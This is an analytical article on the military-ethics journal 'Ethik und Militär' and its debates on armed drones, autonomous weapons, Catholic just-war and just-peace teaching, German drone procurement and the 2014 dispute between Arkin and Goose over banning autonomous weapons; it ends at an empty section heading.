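# The journal "Ethik und Militär" on armed drones, robots and autonomous weapons

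## The journal, its Catholic publisher and the ethics of war

*Ethik und Militär* is a free online journal on military ethics and security policy, published in German and, as *Ethics and Armed Forces*, in English. The Zentrum für ethische Bildung in den Streitkräften (zebis, the Centre for Ethical Education in the Armed Forces) founded it in 2014. zebis belonged to the Catholic military chaplaincy, which works with soldiers of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. The national catalogue entry, the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Ethik und Militär*, lists two issues a year. The journal's back list, *All Issues*, shows the same frequency except in 2016 and 2017, which had one issue each.

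Each issue has a single theme, and past themes include cyberwar, medical personnel under fire, nuclear deterrence and moral injury. According to Ethics and Armed Forces' *About the E-Journal*, the editors write for military chaplains, members of the Bundeswehr and other armed forces, and an interested public. Alongside the essays, a section called the Special carries accounts, mainly by soldiers, of what the theme means in their own service. The editors warn that the articles do not necessarily reflect their own opinion or the publisher's, so an essay under a Catholic imprint may defend a weapon that the Pope's diplomats want to outlaw.

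Two issues deal entirely with armed machines. The journal's first issue, 2014/1, "Anonymous Killing by new Technologies? The Soldier between Conscience and Machine", covers drones and robots. Ten years later the editors returned to the subject in issue 2024/1, "AI and Autonomy in Weapons: War and Conflict out of Control?"

### The publisher and its lessons for soldiers

Veronika Bock, then director of zebis, described the centre's work in her editorial to Ethik und Militär's *Zwischen Persönlichkeitsbildung und Kompetenzerwerb* (2019), an issue on ethics teaching for soldiers. The chaplains do most of their basic ethics teaching in Lebenskundlicher Unterricht, roughly "lessons in the conduct of life". zebis trained the chaplains for these lessons and ran an online portal with teaching material. Its third field of work was the journal, which was meant to bring the same debates to a wider audience.

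Bock justified all this by appealing to conscience. She wrote that conscience is the last authority when soldiers have to decide, but that they are also responsible for its state, so it needs continuous education. The chaplaincy's part is to offer orientation. Church staff thus help form the judgement of soldiers who serve the state, which can cause friction. *First contribution ZKR 2026* (2026), from the Journal for Canon Law, describes the lessons as the ethics programme of the German armed forces and announces an article by Freya Hövemann on the conflicts that the chaplains' involvement may produce.

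zebis is no longer a separate centre. Rüdiger Frank, the journal's copy editor, mentioned this almost in passing in issue 2026/1, Ethics and Armed Forces' *European Security in A Changing World Order* (2026): zebis "has now been integrated" into the new Institute for Peace and Military Ethics. Frank gave no exact date, but he was writing just after the 2026 NATO summit in Ankara. The Institut für Frieden und Militärethik, to use its German name, had held its opening ceremony on 9 June 2026, with a Mass attended by the Catholic military bishop, Franz-Josef Overbeck. Its director is Christian Braun. So the change belongs to about the middle of 2026.

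Frank named only zebis as a body that went into the new institute. He did not mention the chaplaincy's older research institute in Hamburg, the Institut für Theologie und Frieden (Institute for Theology and Peace), which RelBib's *Institut für Theologie und Frieden* dates from 1978. The older institute's *Arbeitsbericht 2015* (2015) lists Bernhard Koch as deputy director. Koch went on writing for the journal, including essays in both issues on armed machines.

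### An editorial as a programme

Bock opened the first issue of Ethics and Armed Forces with the subject of robots, writing that around sixty countries and their armies were working on lethal autonomous systems. She gave no source for the number, and "working on" can mean many things. She then set out the case for such weapons much as a supporter might, saying that they evaluate data in fractions of a second, are never distracted, remove human failings as a source of error, and cause less collateral damage because their attacks are precise. She raised her doubts afterwards, asking whether responsible decision-making requires a conscience and whether programmers can translate empathy and self-reflection into artificial intelligence even approximately.

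She concluded from this example that military ethics needs soldiers who know the work, international lawyers, moral philosophers and perhaps theologians, as well as findings from psychology and political science, because any one of these alone will be one-sided or short-sighted. She also wanted the debate to be international and "contentious", an unusual word in the founding statement of a church publication. The essays were to grow out of zebis's training courses and panel discussions, which already brought together people with different views.

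In 2019 Bock said that the publisher, zebis, based its teaching on the theology of just peace, which she described as deeply concerned with preventing violence. Contributors did not have to share this approach, and many argue in the older terms of just war. Their essays are hard to follow without some knowledge of both.

### Just war and just peace

Just-war theory is the tradition of thought about when people may go to war and what they may do in it. Its theorists treat these as two problems and call the first *jus ad bellum*, the right to go to war. Those who decide on war need a just cause, which today means above all defence against an attack. War must also be a last resort, used only after negotiation and other peaceful means have failed or when they clearly have no chance. Koch, in the 2019 issue of Ethik und Militär, pointed to the legal counterpart in the UN Charter, under which states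 renounce the threat and use of force against one another but keep a right of self-defence until the Security Council has acted. The Council may also authorise force itself.

*Jus in bello* governs conduct during war. Discrimination means that soldiers may aim attacks at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. Proportionality means that the expected unintended harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, a commander may target an ammunition depot next to a block of flats, but not the flats themselves. The commander must still estimate how many residents the explosion will kill, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the depot. There is no formula for this comparison. Both rules are part of international humanitarian law, so they bind armies whether or not philosophers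 accept the theory.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* Koch described as a longtime standard work of military ethics, held politicians responsible for the decision to go to war and soldiers responsible for how they fight it. On this view, soldiers on both sides are moral equals as long as they commit no war crimes. Koch reported that newer authors reject this division. They compare war with self-defence in civilian life, where it matters a great deal who the attacker is. On their view, a soldier has a duty to refuse to take part in an unjustified operation. A conscript may hardly be a legitimate target, while a civilian who directs a campaign of illegitimate violence might be one.

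This poses a problem for armed machines, though Koch was not writing about them in that article. Under Walzer's rules, a machine would have to tell combatants from civilians, which is hard enough when fighters wear no uniforms. If the critics are right, whether someone may be a target depends partly on what that person has done and under what pressure, and it is difficult to see how a sensor could detect that.

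Someone who reasons from just war asks whether particular leaders may go to war, while someone who reasons from just peace asks what would have made the war unnecessary and whether any force used now will leave behind a peace that the people concerned can live in. Jörg Lüer, of the German Catholic commission Justitia et Pax, traces the development of just peace in the German Church to a learning process that began with the political upheaval at the end of the Cold War and led to the bishops' statement *Gerechter Friede* ("Just Peace") in 2000. Following Thomas Aquinas, Koch described the Christian notion of peace as more than a legal order that keeps people from attacking one another. It also includes inner peace and a shared orientation towards a common good. The German bishops' most recent peace statement, *Friede diesem Haus* ("Peace to this household"), dates from early 2024, and the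 journal's editors introduced issue 2025/1 with the statement's central theme, reconciliation and the work of coming to terms with a violent past.

None of this is pacifism. In a lecture to Catholic officers, published by Katholische Militärseelsorge (2025), Overbeck said that Christians have to endure a tension between the commandment of non-violence and the necessity of legitimate defence. He thought it naive to believe that moral appeals alone stop an aggressor, and cynical to believe that only military strength does.

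In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV brought the relation between the two approaches into the news with his first encyclical, a papal teaching letter about the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. According to the US bishops' conference (USCCB, *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love*, 2026), Leo wrote that just-war theory is "now outdated" and had too often served to justify any kind of war. He made an exception for self-defence "in the strictest sense". Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Bulgaria in November, took this to mean that the Pope regards the theory as superseded. Braun was more careful in an analysis for his Institut für Frieden und Militärethik. He asked whether the headlines about a break with just war were accurate, and stressed that Catholic peace ethics is now more strongly directed towards just peace than ever.

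Braun's caution seems right, because Leo still uses the criteria of just war theory, though he has dropped the name. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he complains that people now treat proportionality in the response to aggression as a naive relic, and he insists that nobody may confuse combatants with non-combatants. A right to self-defence in the strictest sense also needs some test of what is strict enough, and last resort and proportionality are the obvious candidates. The main change is that Leo wants the criteria to limit defence and no longer trusts governments that cite them as permission for war.

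### What the Church asks states to do about autonomous weapons

The Holy See, the Pope's government, takes part in United Nations meetings much as a state does. Its main forum on this subject is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states restrict arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi (2013) delivered the *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* to the convention's members in Geneva on 14 November 2013, shortly before the journal's first issue. In Germany, the bishops had already criticized armed drones in 2012 and 2013.

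Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. States can respond with a permanent ban, a moratorium (a halt to development and use while they negotiate) or rules on how armies may use such weapons. The Holy See has asked for all three, in varying combinations. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reports that the Holy See's diplomats were disappointed in 2021 that the convention's expert group had made so little progress, and urged a legally binding instrument. Pope Francis asked the G7 in 2024 to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. In New York on 22 May 2025, the Holy See (2025) strongly supported a treaty prohibiting them by 2026. *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (Altieri, 2026) reports that its representative called for an immediate moratorium on development and use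 in February 2026.

The Holy See's reasons have changed less than its requests. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its observer in Geneva, gave the basic reason in a March 2024 speech that appears in Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). He said that machines are "objects and not subjects", that they cannot truly think, feel or decide, and that nobody can call them to account. On another occasion he used Francis's words to state the conclusion that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* opens with those words.

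Better engineering does not answer this argument, because a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier would still be an object, and there would still be no one who made the decision to kill and can answer for it. But a defender of such weapons can ask why that should outweigh the lives of the civilians a more accurate weapon would spare, and Balestrero's premise does not settle the matter for anyone who judges weapons by their results.

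The diplomats sometimes add a claim that is easier to attack. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* says that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects "capable of complying with international humanitarian law". If complying means understanding a rule and choosing to follow it, this follows from Balestrero's premise. If it means that the weapon's attacks stay within the rules, the claim is a prediction about technology, and it may well be false for some narrow tasks, such as shooting down incoming missiles over open sea.

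Other reasons concern what people and governments will do once they have the weapons. In February 2026 the representative warned that the burden of responsibility disappears along with human judgement, and that this lowers the threshold for conflict. In the Working Group II statement, the diplomats raised a similar worry about weapons that people fire from a distance, saying that remote control has weakened the perception of the destruction and made war colder and more detached. The Holy See therefore has an objection to armed drones too, even though a human crew fires them, which formally meets the demand for human control. Unlike the claim about objects and subjects, these claims depend on evidence about behaviour.

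Leo's encyclical has the most developed criteria. The Vatican text lays down that the chain of responsibility must be identifiable, from those who design and train a system to those who authorise and employ it. Speed must never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision. On civilians Leo writes that any technology which makes it easier to attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict. Taken literally, that covers artillery as well. He derives three requirements that he calls non-negotiable:

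- investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision came about, so that nobody can shift the blame onto the machine;
- people must not delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and must keep it under effective, self-aware and responsible human control;
- states must agree on a shared framework, also internationally, to curb the technological arms race and protect civilians.

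These conditions apply to every system used in war, so they cover more than a ban on one class of weapon would. An officer who approves each strike on the advice of software that nobody can explain is not using an autonomous weapon as diplomats define it, but Leo's second requirement would arguably still apply.

*Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the end of October that the Pope was urging a ban before the next talks in Geneva. The Holy See then brought a working paper to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It asked for a moratorium on development and use, and a specific prohibition of weapons that "target human beings or whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties" (Catholic Culture, *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). It wants binding regulation for the remaining systems (InfoVaticana, *La Santa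 Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026). The missile interceptor over open sea would presumably fall into this last group.

The newer formula looks like a concession compared with the May 2025 call for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons as such, but the change may be smaller than it seems because Balestrero had already spoken of both prohibition and regulation in 2024. It is also stricter than the law of war in one respect. The rule of proportionality lets a commander accept some accidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive, whereas the Holy See would rule out an autonomous weapon if its users can expect any such deaths.

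The paper supports this by arguing that discrimination and proportionality require human virtues that no machine can exercise. It also warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict beyond control. It revives a 2021 Vatican proposal for an international organisation to oversee artificial intelligence, and denies that calling for the technology to be disarmed means opposing progress. InfoVaticana notes that the paper takes no position on just war or the legitimacy of armed defence. It keeps to humanitarian law and demands that any decision to take a life be made by a person who can answer for it.

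## Armed drones for the Bundeswehr

According to the trade paper Behörden Spiegel (2025), the German army bought its first reconnaissance drone in 1969, and from 2010 German forces used the Heron, an unarmed drone leased from Israel, for surveillance in Afghanistan. In 2011 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, set out to buy armed drones. Ethical objections delayed the project until 2022.

In the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *High-Tech-Kriege* (2013), the peace researcher Niklas Schörnig recalled that a "wall of silence" in Germany had at first surrounded both the American drone strikes and the Bundeswehr's own plans. Once the debate had begun, de Maizière called armed drones ethically neutral. In January 2013 he told the Bundestag that Germany could not hold on to the stagecoach while everyone else developed the train (quoted in Koch 2014, *Of Men and Machines*).

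Two Catholic bishops replied on 5 February 2013: Overbeck, the military bishop, and Stephan Ackermann, who chaired Justitia et Pax. Overbeck and Ackermann (2013), in *Gemeinsame Erklärung* ("Joint Declaration"), did not reject armed drones outright. They granted that drones can lower the risk to soldiers, and that politicians owe this consideration to soldiers and their families. But they wanted to know how the weapon would affect the aim of keeping violence to a minimum, and they listed five worries:

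- governments may use force more readily when it costs them fewer of their own soldiers;
- crews may be unable to tell fighters from bystanders, and bystanders may end up bearing the risk that soldiers are spared;
- targeted killing may turn into execution without trial;
- states may start a new arms race;
- the borders of the combat zone may dissolve.

On the third point, they wrote that drones cannot take prisoners and that no mechanism may trigger the killing of a human being. They also recalled that during the Cold War technology had too often determined strategy, when it should have been the other way round. They found the government's answers so far unsatisfactory and recommended a public hearing in the Bundestag.

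Three weeks later, on 26 February 2013, the armed forces had a formal requirement for an interim drone that could carry weapons, according to the government's reply to the Left Party in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschaffung bewaffnungsfähiger Drohnen nach Ende der „gesellschaftlichen Debatte“* (2014). The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats later formed a coalition and promised to examine all questions of international and constitutional law, security policy and ethics before buying "qualitatively new" weapons, above all drones that can do more than reconnaissance. A commentary published by Darmstädter Signal (2013), a group of critical soldiers, correctly predicted that this would prevent a purchase during the parliamentary term.

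### The ambush

Karl Müllner, then head of the air force, wrote for the journal's first issue while the Bundestag's defence committee was preparing its hearing. In *Remote-Controlled Aerial Vehicles*, Müllner (2014) centred his case for arming drones on an ambush he had witnessed in Afghanistan. Insurgents attacked a German patrol while a Heron drone was overhead. The drone gave the soldiers a better picture of the situation, and they fought off the insurgents, who gave up after a short engagement, took their weapons to a hiding place and disappeared.

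The patrol managed without a missile that day, so the argument depends on a hypothetical attack. Müllner thought that if the attackers had been better prepared and more determined, the patrol could not have defended itself without fire from the air, and the Heron's crew could only have watched. The soldiers would have had to call in an allied warplane and wait for it under fire. Someone on the ground would then have had to brief the pilot, who might still have mistaken Germans or civilians for the enemy in the stress of battle. The crew of an armed drone would already have known who was where and could have fired at once.

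Müllner wanted the drone to intervene immediately, but he also praised its crew of two or three for deciding jointly and after careful consideration, whereas a jet pilot has a few seconds to decide. The crew can do both if it has been watching the same area for hours, and he noted that modern drones can stay in the air for up to forty hours. Doing both is harder when a target has only just come into view.

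He saw no moral difference between an armed drone and a manned jet. The drone's pilot sits on the ground, but people act in both cases, under the same law and the same moral rules. He too opposed letting software choose the targets. Armies have tried to strike from out of reach since the bow and arrow, and he thought that anyone who laments the lack of chivalry here is confusing war with a sporting competition. Soldiers accept risks for their comrades, for civilians and for the mission, but in his view they do not owe the enemy any extra risk. He called the demand for it "utterly immoral and extremely cynical".

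In an answer of May 2013, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government said it knew of two cases in which allied armed drones had supported German troops, and two more in which they had supported allied troops in the German-led north of Afghanistan. One strike, on 8 June 2009, targeted an improvised bomb. *Leben unter Drohnen* (Koch 2014) describes another, from November 2010. German soldiers learned that insurgents were planting bombs along a road and asked for American air support, and a drone killed four insurgents without harming any Germans or civilians. Neither case involved a patrol already under fire. The numbers are too small to settle much, since allied drones may have been busy elsewhere, but they suggest that helping ambushed patrols was not the typical use. Marcel Dickow, of the Berlin research institute Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, pointed out to the defence committee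 that the air force and its supporters based their case mostly on close air support for ground troops.

Müllner ended with an April 2013 survey by the Forsa institute, which he thought "speaks for itself". Of those asked, 27% did not want armed drones used at all, 59% could imagine it under certain conditions, such as to prevent danger, and 12% were generally in favour. So 71% were open to armed drones, but 86% did not want them without conditions. The poll supports the ambush case fairly well, but a general purchase much less.

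### Killing without risk

There was little to argue about on the law. The Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt) paper *Völkerrechtliche Fragen beim Einsatz unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge* (2013) treated drones as carriers that do not differ legally from other flying platforms. Stefan Oeter, a professor of international law in Hamburg, agreed. In *Armed Drones* (2014), he explained that humanitarian law regulates the missile and its effects, and that helicopters and jets fire the same missiles without objection.

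For Oeter, the difficulty lies deeper, in the reasons why soldiers may kill at all. A soldier may kill even when he is not in danger himself, because he takes part in a kind of institutionalised self-defence. If he does not fight the enemy, the enemy will turn on his comrades, whom he has a duty to protect. This reasoning already becomes shaky when one side is far stronger, and with armed drones, Oeter argued, it "finally reaches its limits". He was thinking above all of Pakistan, where civilian CIA employees controlled the strikes. They were in no danger and had no bond of comradeship with the soldiers they were protecting in Afghanistan.

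In the same issue, the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman addressed a version of this argument by the American legal scholar Paul Kahn. Kahn holds that most soldiers are morally innocent because they are young, indoctrinated and under pressure. They may kill one another only because each threatens the other, so a side that runs no risk loses its right to kill. Statman (2014), in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*, tested such objections against what he called the Non-Pacifist Assumption, which holds that an argument against drones fails if it would also condemn weapons that everyone accepts. Kahn's argument fails this test because soldiers who fire artillery or cruise missiles from far away also run hardly any risk. It would also rule out nearly all humanitarian interventions, in which the intervening state was never under threat.

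I think this counts against Kahn's argument but less against Oeter's, because Oeter had already conceded that a drone strike differs only slightly from a distant artillery shell. In Oeter's version, the gunner may fire because comrades are in danger, and the drone crew above Müllner's patrol may fire for the same reason.

Oeter called it relatively simple to help an ambushed patrol with artillery or from the air. He worried more about attacks that the drone's own side starts against people it only suspects of being fighters. Carrying a gun proves little in Afghanistan or Yemen, and he mentioned wedding parties that were killed because guests had fired into the air in celebration. He added that farmers who fight occasionally are legally civilians, and that forces may attack them only while they are holding a weapon. Under this rule, the crew in Müllner's story would have been allowed to fire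 during the ambush, but perhaps not after the attackers had hidden their weapons.

Müllner and Oeter both cited the 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, which a German commander called in on two captured tanker trucks and which killed many civilians. Müllner blamed missing information, which longer observation by drones could supply. Oeter blamed haste. He argued that the danger of misjudgement grows as the time between spotting a target and firing shrinks, and that the advantage of drones lies precisely in shortening that time. Manned jets dropped the bombs at Kunduz, so the case proves neither of them right about armed drones. It does suggest that a commander who gains time through better observation should use some of it for checking.

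### Who bears the risk

Statman defended drones mainly as a way to protect civilians. Without drones, he wrote, states would still fight, but with tanks, helicopters and other less precise weapons, which would almost certainly kill more civilians. He added that safer operations make it easier to justify sending soldiers to stop a genocide, and that a few precise strikes may avert a full-scale war.

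Koch was less sure that the other circumstances stay the same. He drew on the British sociologist Martin Shaw's idea of "risk-transfer war", in which Western states keep their own casualties low by moving the danger elsewhere. Koch saw good moral reasons for protecting soldiers, who do not forfeit their rights by coming to the aid of others. But crews who are safe may shoot more readily, which endangers civilians in the war zone. Civilians far from any front are also at risk if drones can strike anywhere. Soldiers are at risk too if governments send them on more missions because remote warfare looks cheap. He asked whether soldiers may pass on all risk when taking risks is part of their profession. He did not say how much they may pass on, and said that there was not yet enough empirical research to know how the risks shift.

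The United States provided some evidence. Peter Rudolf, of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, examined its targeted killings, meaning the planned killing, on a state's orders, of particular people who are not in custody. Rudolf (2014), in *Killing by Drones*, used estimates by the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank:

| Country and period | Leaders killed | All people killed (estimate) |
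|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2004 to mid-April 2013 | 55 | 2,003 to 3,321 |
| Yemen, under Obama, to April 2013 | 34 | 427 to 679 |

Leaders were thus under 3% of the dead in Pakistan and between 5% and 8% in Yemen. Rudolf concluded that most strikes were aimed at low-ranking fighters. This goes slightly too far, because the totals also include bystanders, but the figures do contradict the official picture of a programme against leading terrorists and serious threats. Most CIA strikes in Pakistan appear to have been "signature strikes", in which the agency attacked people because their behaviour fitted a pattern. Rudolf warned that there are no really reliable figures on civilian deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count shows the civilian share of deaths in Pakistan falling from 14% in 2011 to 2.5% in 2012.

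Rudolf quotes a former official who had helped select targets and who said that the United States was using the technology against people it "never would have bothered to capture". This is the hardest of Rudolf's evidence for Statman to answer, because the alternative to a drone for those people was no attack. The official is a single anonymous source, but the remark fits Rudolf's point that detainees were a political burden while Washington was trying to close Guantánamo.

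Müllner considered all this irrelevant to Germany. The Bundestag must approve armed missions and its committees can investigate them, and he called it "almost criminally" ignorant to suggest that the Bundeswehr was on the way to illegal killings. Rudolf's analysis partly supports him, since Rudolf blames the idea of a permanent war and a secretive bureaucracy as much as the drone. But a parliamentary mandate covers a whole mission, not each decision to fire, and Koch expected the inhibition to fall in those individual decisions.

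### The crews

Oeter feared that drone crews would become ethically numb, as if they were playing a computer game. Humanitarian law relies on their conscience whenever they judge proportionality. In *Stress among UAV Operators* (2014), Michael Matthews, a psychologist at the US military academy, could find only one published experiment on the matter. All 30 participants watched videos of the aftermath of a deadly drone mission, half of them after flying a simulated mission on a commercial computer game. Those who had flown reported more stress. This is the opposite of what Oeter would predict, but the experimenters called for tests with trained pilots and better simulators.

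Matthews doubted that post-traumatic stress disorder was the right diagnosis, since crews are not exposed to the trauma. He preferred the idea of moral injury, the harm people suffer when they act against their own moral standards. He also warned that treating moral injury with a drug that removed the guilt might remove a natural barrier to killing.

Later data support his doubts about the diagnosis. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*, found that the adjusted hazard of a diagnosis was 34% lower among enlisted drone operators, while scores on a symptom questionnaire did not differ. These results provide little information about moral injury. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Congress has since used the US defence act for 2026 to order a study of drone crews that covers moral injury as well as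 depression and burnout.

### From leased drones to loitering munitions

The defence committee held its hearing on 30 June 2014. Ursula von der Leyen, by then defence minister, backed armable drones within two days. In September the government called the hearing a "valuable contribution" in the reply printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, but had still not decided what to buy.

In 2018 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the lease of the Heron TP, a larger Israeli drone that can carry missiles. The new coalition agreement, again between Christian and Social Democrats, left arming it to a separate decision after a legal and ethical assessment. In *Werkzeuge für den Völkerrechtsbruch* ("Tools for Breaking International Law"), the human rights lawyer Andreas Schüller (2020) opposed arming the drone. He argued that the government's promise to use drones lawfully was worth little while it held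 legal views that courts and many scholars reject.

The defence ministry organised a public debate in 2020 and invited opponents, including the lawyer and peace activist Becker (2020). The defence committee held another hearing that October. The Max-Planck-Institut's opinion for the Bundestag, *Völkerrechtliche, verfassungsrechtliche und ethische Bewertung einer möglichen Bewaffnung ferngeführter, unbemannter Luftfahrzeugsysteme*, again found no general legal ban on buying or using armed drones. In December the Social Democrats nevertheless refused their consent. Their leaders said the country had not debated the question enough, although the debate had lasted eight years. The party's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned from that post in protest.

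A year later the same party agreed with the Greens and Liberals to allow armed drones, under binding conditions, to protect soldiers abroad. The Bundestag's committees released the money for the missiles in April 2022. Behörden Spiegel connects this with the events of that spring, when Russia had just invaded Ukraine. The war no doubt made the vote easier, but the coalition had agreed to allow armed drones before the invasion. A human crew chooses the Heron TP's targets and fires each missile, as Müllner had wanted.

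The next purchases were loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they have a target, then dive into it and explode. The Bundeswehr ordered some for trials in 2025, and in February 2026 the budget committee approved the first large orders, from the German companies Helsing and Stark. The operator still decides whether to attack. But if jamming cuts the radio link, onboard software can keep tracking the target and finish the approach, and the operator may then be unable to call the weapon back. Helsing promises a human "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. As Koch explains these terms, a person in the loop controls a process, while a person on the loop only monitors it, so monitoring alone could satisfy Helsing's promise.

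Loitering munitions also have little to do with the ambush. They are weapons for a war against another army and are closer to artillery than to a drone protecting a patrol from above, so Statman's comparison fits them better than it fitted the drones of 2014.

### Did the journal make a difference?

There is evidence that the journal took part in the debate, but none that it influenced policy. In zebis' *Kontroversen der Militärethik & Sicherheitskultur* (2014), the German edition of the first issue, Bock gave the journal's purpose as advancing the debate, a more modest aim than changing policy. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Völker-, verfassungsrechtliche sowie sicherheitspolitische und ethische Fragen im Zusammenhang mit unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen* (2014) lists the experts for the June 2014 hearing, and none of them wrote for the issue or came from zebis or the churches. However, Koch joined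 the public debate outside the journal with his newspaper essay *Leben unter Drohnen* in February 2014.

The bishops have a slightly better claim to influence, because they had asked for a public hearing and the Bundestag held one almost seventeen months later. But the coalition had promised its own review, and no official paper credits the bishops with either the hearing or the review. There is clearer evidence that the air force sought to influence the church. Müllner wrote that the air force had been arguing for armed drones in political, church and peace-ethics forums for well over two years, and the Catholic journal on military ethics gave it another place to do so.

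## The 2014 dispute over banning autonomous weapons

While German politicians argued about remotely piloted drones, campaigners abroad had started a dispute about autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", the usual term at the time. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013. In May 2014 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first talks on the subject, which lasted four days. The journal's first issue opened with an essay against a ban, followed by one in favour.

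Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the essay against a ban, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, which had first appeared in 2013. The US Army partly funded his work. Stephen Goose, head of the arms division of Human Rights Watch, replied on behalf of the campaign for a ban with *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014). He had helped to bring about the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

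### A robot that keeps the law better than soldiers

Arkin began with soldiers' poor record of obeying the law of war and listed possible reasons for it. Heavy losses make troops want revenge. Officers change too often, orders are unclear, and training is poor. Soldiers use insulting names for an enemy they often cannot identify, their superiors press them for a high body count, and some enjoy the power to kill. About 150 years of humanitarian law have not ended the violations. Arkin did not despise soldiers for them, since modern war puts them in conditions "under which no human being was ever designed to function". But he concluded that humans are the weakest point in the chain of steps leading to a killing.

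A robot would lack several of these weaknesses. It does not have to protect itself, so when it cannot tell whether someone is a fighter, it can hold its fire and risk destruction, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. Its designers can leave out anger and fear, and it can combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also watch the soldiers it works with and report their violations, and Arkin thought its presence alone might prevent some.

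His most concrete example was the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributed the mistake to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress take in new information only as far as it fits what they already believe, so a crew that expects an attack sees an attacker. Robots, he wrote, need not have this weakness. The case shows how people fail, but it is not evidence that software would have done better. Programmers also have expectations, and a system they design for one kind of encounter may misclassify another just as persistently.

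Arkin argued that if robots eventually complied with humanitarian law better than soldiers do, armies that used them would kill fewer civilians, and there might then be a moral duty to use them. The robots would not need to be perfect or have the full moral faculties of a human being. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch, one of his opponents, had itself spoken of a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities.

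But much of the argument supports unmanned weapons in general. The crew of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger, and the crew can wait and use the same sensors. Only the robot's speed and lack of emotion depend on having no human operator. Goose similarly wrote that armies can have the benefits with autonomous systems that remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase he left governments to define.

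Arkin acknowledged that his only evidence was a prototype his laboratory had tested in simulation, and he called such work "baby-steps". He expected success "not soon and not easily", and mainly under what he called bounded morality, where a robot only has to follow the rules of one narrow kind of mission. He argued that armies should introduce such robots gradually and use them alongside soldiers. He was thinking of future wars between states and did not consider the robots a short-term option for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time.

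These limits weaken much of his humanitarian case. Soldiers most often face an enemy they cannot identify in insurgencies, and he had given this difficulty as one of the reasons for atrocities. If armies may use the robots only where there are few civilians, the robots cannot save many civilians. Arkin (2015) later named some suitable missions, including guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone and clearing rooms. Civilians are rare in a demilitarised zone, but they may well be present in a room that a robot is sent to clear.

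### The case for a ban

Goose thought the most powerful objection was perhaps the moral one, that it is wrong to let machines decide who lives and who dies. He reported that critics had called this the ultimate attack on human dignity, and argued that compassion is the key check on killing. Arkin had counted robots' lack of emotion as an advantage because he was thinking of rage and fear. Both have a point, because a robot without emotions would not take revenge but would also not spare anyone its rules allowed it to kill.

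Goose turned to the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on the law of war, to give the moral objection legal force. Under it, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people even where no specific rule does. Goose thought autonomous weapons would violate both. His evidence on public conscience was his organisation's experience that most people react to the idea with visceral disgust, which is weak evidence for a legal claim. Arkin granted that one could argue from the clause, but thought this would be difficult until lawyers agree on what it means.

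Goose argued that telling a combatant from a civilian often requires judging intentions, which people can do largely because they understand others as fellow humans. Intentions also matter when the target is clearly a soldier, since the law protects soldiers once they are wounded or surrender. A soldier lying next to his rifle who moves his arm may be reaching for the rifle or for a bandage, or trying to raise his hand in surrender. A sensor can register the arm and the rifle, but whether anyone may shoot him depends on what he is trying to do.

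Arkin counted recognizing such people among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve. His best answer is that a robot can wait and see, which a soldier at close range may not dare to do. Waiting would help a wounded man whom a robot on the ground has found, but not one whom a missile is already approaching. In either case, somebody still has to take the man prisoner.

Goose saw proportionality as an even greater obstacle. He quoted the US Air Force, which calls it "an inherently subjective determination", and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which speaks of common sense and good faith. A slight change in the facts can alter the judgment, so it is hard to see how a programmer could make it in advance. Arkin said little about how a robot would make it. He required proof that a weapon can respect proportionality before anyone uses it, and the narrow missions he had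 in mind would rarely raise the question.

Goose and Arkin also disagreed about the accountability gap. If an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible, whether the operator, the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. Goose argued that this matters because the prospect of punishment deters crimes and a conviction gives victims the recognition that someone wronged them. Arkin answered that a robot is not a moral agent, so people remain responsible for it as they are for any other weapon, from the scientist to the soldier. His answer addresses who ought to be held responsible, but not how a court could convict a particular person who neither intended nor foresaw the killing.

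Goose also feared an arms race. Once one state had such weapons, others would feel they had to follow, and less advanced countries could copy any system they obtained. Dictators would no longer have to worry that their troops might refuse to fire on certain people. Arkin mentioned the idea of giving robots a right to refuse orders, but a dictator could buy a model without it.

### Precaution and precedent

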